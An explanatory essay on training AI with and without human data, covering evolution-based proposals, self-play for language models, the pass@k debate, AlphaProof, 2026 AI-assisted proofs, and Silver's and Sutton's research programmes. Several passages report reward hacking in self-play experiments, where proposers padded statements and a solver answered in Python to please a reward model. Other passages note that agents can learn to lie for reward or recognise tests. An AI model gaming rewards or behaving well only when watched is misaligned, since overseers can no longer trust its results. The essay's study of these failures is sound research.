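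The computation required is another obstacle. The essay suggests that developers might agree to evolve the agents if doing so took three times as much computation as training an ordinary AI system, but probably not if it took a thousand times as much. By Cotra's estimate, a full rerun of evolution would take far more than that. Designers could greatly reduce the computation by leaving out bodies and copying memories into newborn agents, but each shortcut makes the process less like the one that produced human values. A commenter argues that after enough shortcuts, researchers would just be training a neural network to do things that seem nice.

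A version that needs less computation would skip most of evolution and train agents together in games that reward cooperation. Another commenter thinks this could produce fairness and a dislike of betrayal, but doubts that it would produce kindness towards weaker creatures. An agent benefits from cooperating when its partner can return a favour or punish a betrayal, and an animal has little ability to do either to a much more powerful agent. If AI systems became far more capable than people, we would be in the same position as the animal.

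### What Ineffable Intelligence has said

Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning without human data. He told WIRED in April 2026 (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*) that training agents in simulations would help with safety, because researchers could see how an agent treated others, including less intelligent ones. Ravi Mhatre, an investor in the company, told WIRED that Silver's approach might be a better route to aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour.

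Mhatre has a point, since a system that imitates people can learn to lie and cheat as they do. But an agent can also learn to lie by trial and error if lying earns it more reward. Leaving out human behaviour also removes examples of honesty and kindness, so designers would need another source for those qualities.

The simulations would help find agents that openly mistreat weaker ones, but would be less useful for distinguishing an agent that cares about others from one that behaves well because its reward currently depends on it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give an agent chances to gain by harming a weaker one without apparent consequences, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the test.

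In *The Superlearner* (2026), Index Ventures, an investor in the company, reports pressing Silver on governance and quotes him as wanting the company to represent "the best of humanity, for humanity", but gives no details of how the company would control what it builds. According to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, the company had published no papers, demonstrations or timetable by the summer of 2026. Outside researchers therefore cannot yet examine its simulations or the rewards it uses in them.

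## Language models: what they borrow and what reinforcement learning adds

Today's most capable systems take the opposite route to Silver's and start with pretraining on human text. Pretraining on books, websites, scientific papers and computer code gives a model language, facts and many records of how people solved problems. Developers usually train it next on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

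In a common version of this last stage, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The program makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

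The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and pretraining provides one. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

### What "zero" leaves out

Several training methods have "zero" in their names, after AlphaGo Zero. They use no human solutions, and some use no human questions either, but all of them start from a model already trained on human text.

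The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. Its developers skipped the example answers and applied reinforcement learning directly to a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They supplied questions and final answers, and the model had to find its own reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It also began to stop and correct itself partway through a solution, though Zichen Liu and colleagues soon found that the pretrained model already did this occasionally. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

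Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced later in 2025, also removed the human questions. The model writes small programming puzzles, such as working out what input would make a program print a given output, and a Python interpreter checks its solutions. R-Zero, from Chengsong Huang and colleagues, does the same for mathematics, but without a checker. One copy of a model writes problems, another answers each one many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

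Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied self-play to everyday requests. A Challenger writes the requests and gets more reward when a separate network, the reward model, gives the Solver's answers low scores. The trained model beat its starting version 40.6 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent for a model trained on a collection of ready-made requests. Against itself, the starting version would win a third of the time and draw another third. Self-play can evidently replace a collection of requests, at least for a small model, though only this last stage of training was data-free.

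| Method | Human questions during reinforcement learning | What decides the reward | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes, with final answers | Comparison with the known answer | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Absolute Zero | No | A Python interpreter | Pretrained Qwen models |
| R-Zero | No | The model's most common answer | Pretrained models, including Qwen |
| Language Self-Play | No | A reward model, plus the starting model's own rating of quality | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions |

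### One proposer and one solver

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, use such a loop to prepare a model for a single hard programming problem. The proposer and the solver are the same eight-billion-parameter model with different small add-ons, and only the add-ons change during training. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer receives the target problem and some of its earlier practice problems, with the solver's success rate on each. It writes a program, then a new problem that the program solves.
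2. A filter rejects programs that crash, take too long or always give the same output. The system runs the rest on test inputs to get the correct outputs.
3. The solver attempts the new problems and some old ones without seeing the proposer's programs. An attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program updates both add-ons.

If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward for that problem is

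r = 1 − 2 |s − ½|

The reward is 1 for a problem the solver gets right half the time, 0.5 for one it gets right a quarter or three-quarters of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. This keeps the practice problems near the difficulty where a pass or a fail is most informative.

In one target problem, the task is to find, for each number in a list, the largest divisor it shares with K − 1 other numbers in the list. If the list is 4, 6, 9 and K is 2, the answers are 2, 3 and 3. The proposer generated practice problems on parts of the solution, such as counting how many numbers in the list each divisor divides.

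On a set of hard problems, the loop raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, even though it had no way to check answers to those problems. It didn't help when the original model almost never found the right answer. Yoshiyama and colleagues had also restricted the set to problems that the model solved at least once in 512 attempts. The gain therefore shows that self-play can make a rare success common, but it provides little evidence about problems that the model could never solve.

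### Why the loop stalls

A proposer and solver could in principle keep improving each other forever. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop for much longer than earlier teams had and examined why these loops stop improving. The solver tried to prove 3,323 statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one.

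When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, the proposer learned an easy way to earn it. More than 80 per cent of its statements came to end in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the targets, and the endings grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these statements, which gave it more to practise on, but it proved fewer of the targets. Minimo, which started from axioms alone, also made its conjectures harder mostly by lengthening them. In Language Self-Play, the solver sometimes exploited the reward, answering most requests in Python because one reward model gave such answers high scores.

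Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each statement for relevance and clarity. They multiply this score by a difficulty reward of 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the solver proves the statement. The difficulty reward is zero for statements the solver never proves and for the easiest 30 per cent. A convoluted statement proved once in eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.4, gets 0.875 × 0.4, or 0.35. A clear statement proved in half the attempts, with a Guide score of 1, gets 0.5.

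With the Guide, the fitted curve levelled off at 67.1 per cent of targets proved, compared with 65.5 per cent without it. This 1.6-point gain is small, given that the fit could vary by 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unproved targets mattered more. A proposer that never saw them produced plenty of difficult statements, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The solver can also cause a stall. Some training methods make its answers so uniform that it proves each statement either every time or never. The proposer then gets no reward and stops learning.

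Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the proposer just moves at random from proved theorems to their neighbours. Because very few of these theorems may be worth having, Chen and Li suggest steering the proposer towards variety.

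Much of the direction in Bailey's experiment came from people. They wrote most of the problems behind the targets, and the team repeatedly read the proposer's output and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the faults it found. The Guide's standard for a clean, natural statement presumably came from people too, through pretraining on human mathematics.

### New abilities or sharper ones

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

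pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16 to 45 per cent. But its average pass@256 has fallen from over 99 per cent to 50, because it no longer solves the second problem at all, whereas 256 attempts at 2 per cent each would almost certainly have included a success.

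In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one comparison, each model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The pretrained model solved every problem that the trained model solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods mostly sharpen existing abilities.

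Guessing can inflate pass@k, however. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue's team read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes and found that most of these problems had at least one sound solution. They also saw the same pattern on programming tasks, where lucky guesses are much less likely. Xumeng Wen and colleagues responded with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a language model judges the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even with many attempts.

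The other main reply was that the training had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, using a method they called ProRL. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the trained model still did worse than the starting model when both had many attempts.

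In late 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran a cleaner test using artificial arithmetic problems, which let them control all of the models' training data. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the problems were slightly harder than those it could already solve. It could also help a model apply a skill in a new kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that setting.

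Bailey's 2026 results suggest the same conclusion. Ordinary reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of the targets, and self-play with the Guide proved almost 10 per cent of these. Part of that gain may come from the self-play run making about twice as many attempts. Unequal attempts also weaken the most striking comparison, in which the seven-billion-parameter model ended up proving more targets than a model with 671 billion parameters. The smaller model had around 1,600 attempts at each target, compared with four for the larger one.

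As of late 2026, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if the training is long and the problems are well chosen, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without some initial ability from pretraining.

The distinction also matters less on long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the task more than a third of the time. The model can then do a task it almost never completed before, even though it has learned no new steps.

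### AlphaProof's human and machine-made parts

AlphaProof combines human data with a very large amount of practice. According to the 2025 *Nature* paper by Thomas Hubert and colleagues, DeepMind pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it on human proofs written in Lean.

To give AlphaProof practice, the team collected about a million problems that people had written in ordinary mathematical language. A language model translated them into about 80 million Lean statements, an average of 80 per problem. Many translations changed the meaning, but this did little harm, because even a mistranslated problem is an exact statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then trained on the proofs it found.

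For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practised on hundreds of thousands of variations of each one. Bailey and colleagues point out that a fixed version of DeepMind's Gemini model wrote these variations. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

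AlphaProof began with a hundred thousand human proofs and generated about a thousand times as many. Nearly every problem it practiced on was still a version of one that a person had thought worth asking, so it avoided the difficulty the proposer had in Bailey's experiment. Minimo, which had no human problems, reached proofs of only nine steps. But it also used far less computation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the human problems.

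### Does human data set a ceiling?

A model trained only to imitate people can do better than the people who produced its data, so the simplest form of the ceiling claim is false. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000 could play at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so a network that always chooses the most likely move avoids many of them. Such a network is still unlikely to find a good move that none of those players would consider.

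A stronger form of the claim is that training on human text prevents a model from discovering anything people haven't already discovered. Famous open problems in mathematics are a good test of this because they have no published solutions to copy. Several were solved in 2026, with widely varying human contributions.

In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it increased the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). The model at first doubted its result, and Anthropic credits "some encouraging prompts" with getting it to finish.

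In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches to satisfy a list of rules that each involve at most three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis held that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially with n. Hundreds of studies relied on it, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The new algorithms take 2 to the power o(n) steps, so the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's version also counts the solutions, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

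Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. But people had already defined the problem, formulated the hypothesis and studied both for decades. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, three scientists then spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read.

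Anthropic also credits an internal Claude model with proving Valiant's conjecture, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a grid of numbers, which is a sum of products like the better-known determinant but with no minus signs. As NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) summarises the theorem, no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid.

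A person did much more to guide the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November. He had prepared for the problem since he was a student. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace the calculus, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

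In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), Alpöge writes that he led the work to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He has not published his prompts or the amount of computation used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out, so nobody else can measure exactly how much he and Claude each contributed.

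The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct and notes that Mathlib is the only other library it directly depends on. People built Mathlib over many years, and it includes the formal statement of the hypothesis. Human knowledge therefore entered the proof through Mathlib's definitions and basic theorems, as well as through Claude's pretraining and Alpöge's guidance.

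### What the proofs leave open

These results refute the claim that models trained on human text can't go beyond what people have already discovered, but they don't show that the models found anything people could never have discovered. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through the draft in late November.

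They also provide no evidence that a system could have reached the same theorems without human text. The models worked on conjectures people had stated, using concepts people had invented. Pretraining on human text may have saved them most of the search, as a library of earlier solutions would.

Silver and Sutton's case for experience still holds in a narrower form, which is that inherited habits of thought may keep a system from making some discoveries. One detail of the October results fits this claim. GeekWeek reports that the two companies' models reached nearly identical proofs on the same day, quite possibly because both had learned from the same papers. But a problem may have only one natural solution, which a system without human knowledge would also find. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare the methods of models trained on text with those of a system that has no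 human knowledge but is strong enough to attempt the same problems.

Looking for unfamiliar ideas in the machine-made proofs would be a weaker test and would take a long time. Alpöge says a written version of his proof came to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press that the computer's check had nearly convinced him, but that he didn't yet understand the proof (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

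Mathematics also suits these methods unusually well, because software can check any number of attempts. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. In a field without a reliable checker, human judgement may still limit what a model can learn.

### Models with an early cutoff date

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on human knowledge by leaving some of it out of the training data. The simplest way is to train only on text from before a chosen date, then ask the model for something people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposes a cutoff of 1911. *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) describes the test as whether such a system could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915.

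Success would be impressive, but far from learning from scratch. By 1911 physicists already had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The system would have to supply only the last few years of a development that took centuries. Its answer could be clearly marked by how much it predicts the Sun bends passing starlight. Einstein's 1911 prediction was about 0.83 seconds of arc, and his finished theory gives about twice that.

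Failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1911. In 2025 a team that included researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Each has four billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A model this small would probably fail to derive general relativity whatever the date of its training data. A fair comparison would need a second model of the same size, trained on an equal amount of modern text and tested on problems that are still open.

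Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. A scanned book may have a modern introduction or the wrong date, and a single sentence about curved spacetime could give away the central idea. In reinforcement learning, the people who choose the practice problems know which theory the model is supposed to find, so their choices could also hint at it.

A series of cutoff dates would be more informative than one. Researchers could train models on equal amounts of text up to 1900, 1800 and 1700, then give each the same reinforcement learning, to see how quickly ability falls as models start with less human knowledge. The series could not get close to zero human knowledge, because even the oldest surviving texts come from people who already had language, farming and numbers.

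## Where current systems and research programmes stand between the two extremes

Training a language model on older text limits only one of the six channels through which human knowledge enters a system. The table shows what people contributed to eight systems through each channel.

| System | Examples | Rules or simulator | Reward or target | Choice of tasks | Architecture and algorithm | Tuning |
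|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | Exact rules, for play and for planning | Win, draw or loss | Three board games | Convolution, tree search | Search settings from AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero | None | Game programs, for play only | Result or score | Three board games, 57 Atari games | Convolution, tree search, learned model | Board-game search settings from AlphaZero |
| Dreamer (in Minecraft) | None | A game with simplified controls | 12 items ending with a diamond | One game | Learned world model | One configuration for many kinds of task |
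| AdA | None | A hand-built 3D world | Goals made from simple relations | Human-designed generator, automatic selection | Transformer with memory of past attempts | Team compared several designs and sizes |
| Zero-data pretraining | None | A simple machine with eight instructions | Predicting the next byte | Programs from a learned generator | Transformer | Team checked losses on web text and DNA |
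| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, plus human proofs | Lean | A proof that Lean accepts | A million human problems, in 80 million translations | Neural network, tree search | Team's own choices |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens, but no worked solutions in the last stage | Programs that check answers | Predicting text, then matching known answers | Human questions | Transformer | Includes the tuning of its pretrained model |
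| A frontier language model | Trillions of tokens, plus example answers | Checkers and practice environments | Predicting text, human ratings, automatic checks | Whatever people wrote about, plus designed tasks | Transformer | Many smaller trial runs |

The last column is the least certain, because developers rarely report how many settings they tried.

### Entries that people could dispute

MuZero's search does not use the rules of the game, so it can fairly be described as having no built-in knowledge of them. But programs containing the rules still had to run MuZero's training games.

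Dreamer saw no human play, but the team rewarded it for getting 12 useful items. Watching an expert would have taught it much the same about which items to get.

AlphaProof is harder to place because it learned from both human proofs and its own. Silver and Sutton present it as an example of learning from experience, since it generated most of the proofs itself. But it learned from the human proofs first, when it could find few on its own.

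Of these systems, the language models get the least human knowledge from their architecture. A transformer has no built-in grammar or dictionary, and the same design can also predict music or DNA. AlphaZero's convolution and tree search suit a much narrower range of problems.

One system is clearly closer to learning from scratch than another only if it takes in no more human knowledge through any channel and less through at least one. By this test, MuZero is closer than AlphaZero on board games. AlphaZero has no examples but is given a perfect simulator, while a language model has trillions of words but no exact rules for most of what it does. These two can't be ranked, because there is no agreed way to weigh one kind of help against the other.

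Only the language models in the table come close to general capability, and they all started with human text. AdA is the most adaptable agent in the table that had no human examples, but it works only in XLand. The difference in computation weakens this as evidence for the importance of human data. Developers have trained leading language models with far more computation than DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, and no publicly known project has used a comparable amount on a system without human examples.

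In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel passed on a related worry from the philosopher Toby Ord. MuZero is a general method for training specialised agents, and Ord wondered whether rewards carry too little information for an agent to learn more than one thing at a time. Sutton replied that DeepMind had never tried to build one agent for all the games. He sees a person as living in a single world, where chess and Atari are different situations. But he also said that no current method reliably transfers learning between situations, and that when networks do generalise well, researchers have adjusted them until they did.

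AdA is a partial answer to Ord, since a single network learned to handle a huge variety of tasks. But those tasks all shared the same physics, so the result doesn't show that one agent could learn chess, cookery and law together.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known argument for leaving human knowledge out of AI. The essay argues that building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and methods that rely on search and learning eventually overtake such systems as computers improve. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) gives chess and computer vision as his main examples. The blogger galtay quotes Sutton as wanting "agents that can discover like we can,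 not which contain what we have discovered".

Suppose built-in knowledge reduces the computation a method needs by a factor of 100. If the computation available to a method without that knowledge grows fivefold each year, as it has for leading language models, that method would catch up in under three years. But the saving from some kinds of knowledge grows with the length of the task. In the 20-step task, feedback after every step reduced the number of attempts from a trillion to 80. Faster computers may never make up for the lack of that kind of knowledge.

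The lesson also depends on human knowledge getting in the way later, since otherwise a system could start with it and still scale up. Sutton told Patel that this combination isn't bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people become psychologically attached to the knowledge they put in. If he is right, the problem lies with researchers, and a team could avoid it. AlphaProof's team started with human proofs and still had the system learn mostly through practice.

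The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the success in computer vision depended on convolution, which people designed, so human ingenuity had moved to another part of the system. Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and might not hold for the next 70.

People cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" both for and against language models. The models use enormous amounts of computation and contain almost no hand-written rules about language, but their training text is full of human knowledge, and the supply of such text is limited. Sutton accepts both points and told his audience at MIT in May 2026 that "we just have to see" whether something else overtakes language models.

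The essay's main examples concern knowledge that programmers wrote into the system, so they don't settle the matter for language models, which get their knowledge from examples. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of a system that did better after its designers removed human examples. The versions of AlphaStar trained without human games, however, did far worse.

The supply of human text may soon limit training. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* cites an Epoch AI projection that developers will use up the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. By the 6NT rule, training a trillion-parameter model on all of it once would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than four times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers could then train larger models on the same text or repeat it, but they couldn't keep adding new human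 writing as fast as they add computation.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it, because a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. In one of their examples, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, climb trees and remember where it buried its food.

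This hypothesis doesn't rule out human data. Silver and Sutton note that the environment may include people and the reward may come from human feedback. The hypothesis also leaves open how much experience the agent would need. Bacteria live in the same forest as the squirrel and reproduce successfully without any of its skills, so a reward leads to intelligence only when there isn't an easier way to earn it. Even then, an agent may never find the reward. For example, OpenAI's Minecraft agent earned almost nothing when it started from random parameters.

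In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to representing reward as a single number. An agent that tracks several goals separately can adjust when their importance changes, whereas a single total does not show which goal produced it. They also argued that maximising one number is more dangerous, because anything the designers left out is ignored.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved that rewards that depend only on the current situation and action can't express some simple tasks. For example, suppose a driver passes two junctions and should keep to the same side at both, but either side will do. Such rewards can't express this task because the reward at the second junction can't depend on which side the driver chose at the first.

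- For left-left to beat left-right, r₂(left) must be greater than r₂(right).
- For right-right to beat right-left, r₂(right) must be greater than r₂(left).

No reward can meet both conditions unless the agent's description of the second junction includes what it did at the first. The theorem therefore shows why designers need to be careful about how they describe the world to an agent, but it is only a mild objection to the hypothesis.

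### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay proposed a research programme based on these ideas. Its agents would learn continuously for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They would act through computers and instruments, perhaps a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory. Each agent would also build a world model to predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

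Silver and Sutton think the success of language models led researchers to neglect the parts of reinforcement learning needed for agents that learn from their own experience. Human raters replaced learned estimates of future reward, and models that had read human text had less need to explore. Silver and Sutton argue that these shortcuts gave the models great breadth but left them unable to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero did.

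The mathematical proofs of 2026 went beyond existing human knowledge, which contradicts the essay's claim that reinforcement learning built around human data can't take agents that far. But language models are also trained on problems whose solutions software can check. Silver and Sutton recommend this kind of reward, so the proofs support that part of their view.

The essay also does not recommend that agents start from nothing, and it describes human data and experience as compatible. A dog, for instance, learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience.

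Sutton has since taken a harder line on replacing human text with text or simulated data that developers generate. He told a podcast in 2026 that relying on such data is "just a big mistake". Someone has to decide what to generate, so the data still depends on human judgement, and no generator can reproduce other people's minds or the full complexity of the physical world.

Experiments give Sutton partial support. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models get worse when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no such decline when generated text supplements human text instead of replacing it. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion generated tokens. Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where software can reject wrong answers whatever their source.

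### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company takes the programme further than the essay did. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner", which would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. It would learn in "a world built to teach it", without pretraining or anyone to imitate. Huang and Lin hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. Both are partners at the investment firm Sequoia, which co-led the company's first funding round, so they have a financial interest in the plan.

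Their main evidence is that AlphaGo's rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 when DeepMind removed the human games. This exaggerates the effect, because more than three-quarters of the improvement came while DeepMind was still using human games. The version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which also learned from human games, reached 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The last 327 points also reflect other changes, such as the removal of hand-designed board features.

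The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). This was the largest seed round, or first major investment, that any European company had raised. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

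Even this much money buys very little computation by the standards of evolution. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at its full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, $1.1 billion would pay for about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about four times the estimate for Grok 4. That is a fifty-millionth of the 10³⁵ FLOP estimate for rerunning every human life, and 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor. Newer chips would narrow these gaps only slightly. The superlearner will have to learn far more efficiently than evolution and human history did, and its designers will have to make this possible through its algorithm and simulated worlds.

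In September 2026 the company named six new "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, was the first author of the paper on Disco57, the learning rule that a program discovered. Kahn adds that Oh, Chris Apps and Wojciech Czarnecki all worked with Silver on AlphaStar. They have therefore seen how badly a system can do without human examples when rewards are hard to find.

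News coverage had reported no results from the company by early December 2026, so the case for its plan still depends on the track record of the people behind it.

### Oak Lab

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. They hope to do this in five to ten years.

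Oak Lab's plan depends on what Sutton calls the big world hypothesis. The world is so much larger than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance, so it has to keep learning wherever it is. An employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues. Sutton also thinks that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, which is a reason to doubt Ineffable Intelligence's approach. Sutton and Silver, who wrote the 2025 essay together, agree that machines should learn from experience but disagree about how much of it a simulation can provide.

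Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps that the agent repeats. A baby with a rattle, similar to an example Sutton uses in his lectures, shows how they fit together:

1. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as the sound of the rattle.
2. It sets itself the task of making the sound happen again.
3. It learns an "option", a way of behaving that achieves this, such as shaking its arm.
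4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
5. It uses that model in planning, where shaking the rattle becomes a single step.

The results can supply new features, so the agent could in principle build increasingly abstract ideas without anyone choosing its tasks. Most possible tasks aren't worth learning, though, which would be a problem for this agent as it is for other systems that invent tasks.

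Oak Lab's first research post addresses a smaller problem. In ordinary training, one step size often controls how strongly an error changes every parameter, so a network learns from noise as well as from useful signals. Sutton's IDBD algorithm, from 1992, gives each parameter its own step size, e^β, and changes β after each prediction by

Δβ = θ × g × h

where g is the parameter's latest correction, h is a fading record of its recent changes, and θ is a small constant. If the latest correction points the same way as the recent ones, the input is probably useful and its step size grows. Corrections from noise tend to reverse each other, which shrinks the step size. Suppose θ is 0.1 and g × h is 0.2 for a useful input and −0.2 for a noisy one. After 100 predictions, the useful input's step size has grown 7.4-fold and the other has shrunk by the same factor, so one is about 55 times the other.

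Sutton and Javed have extended this method to neural networks as NetworkIDBD. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that, in their tests, it learned the real pattern where ordinary training fitted the noise. This result covers only one component, and the lab is still a long way from a general agent. Sutton said at MIT that he had no large-scale examples of OaK to show because networks still can't learn continually without forgetting old skills or losing the ability to learn new ones. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling the forgetting "totally curable".

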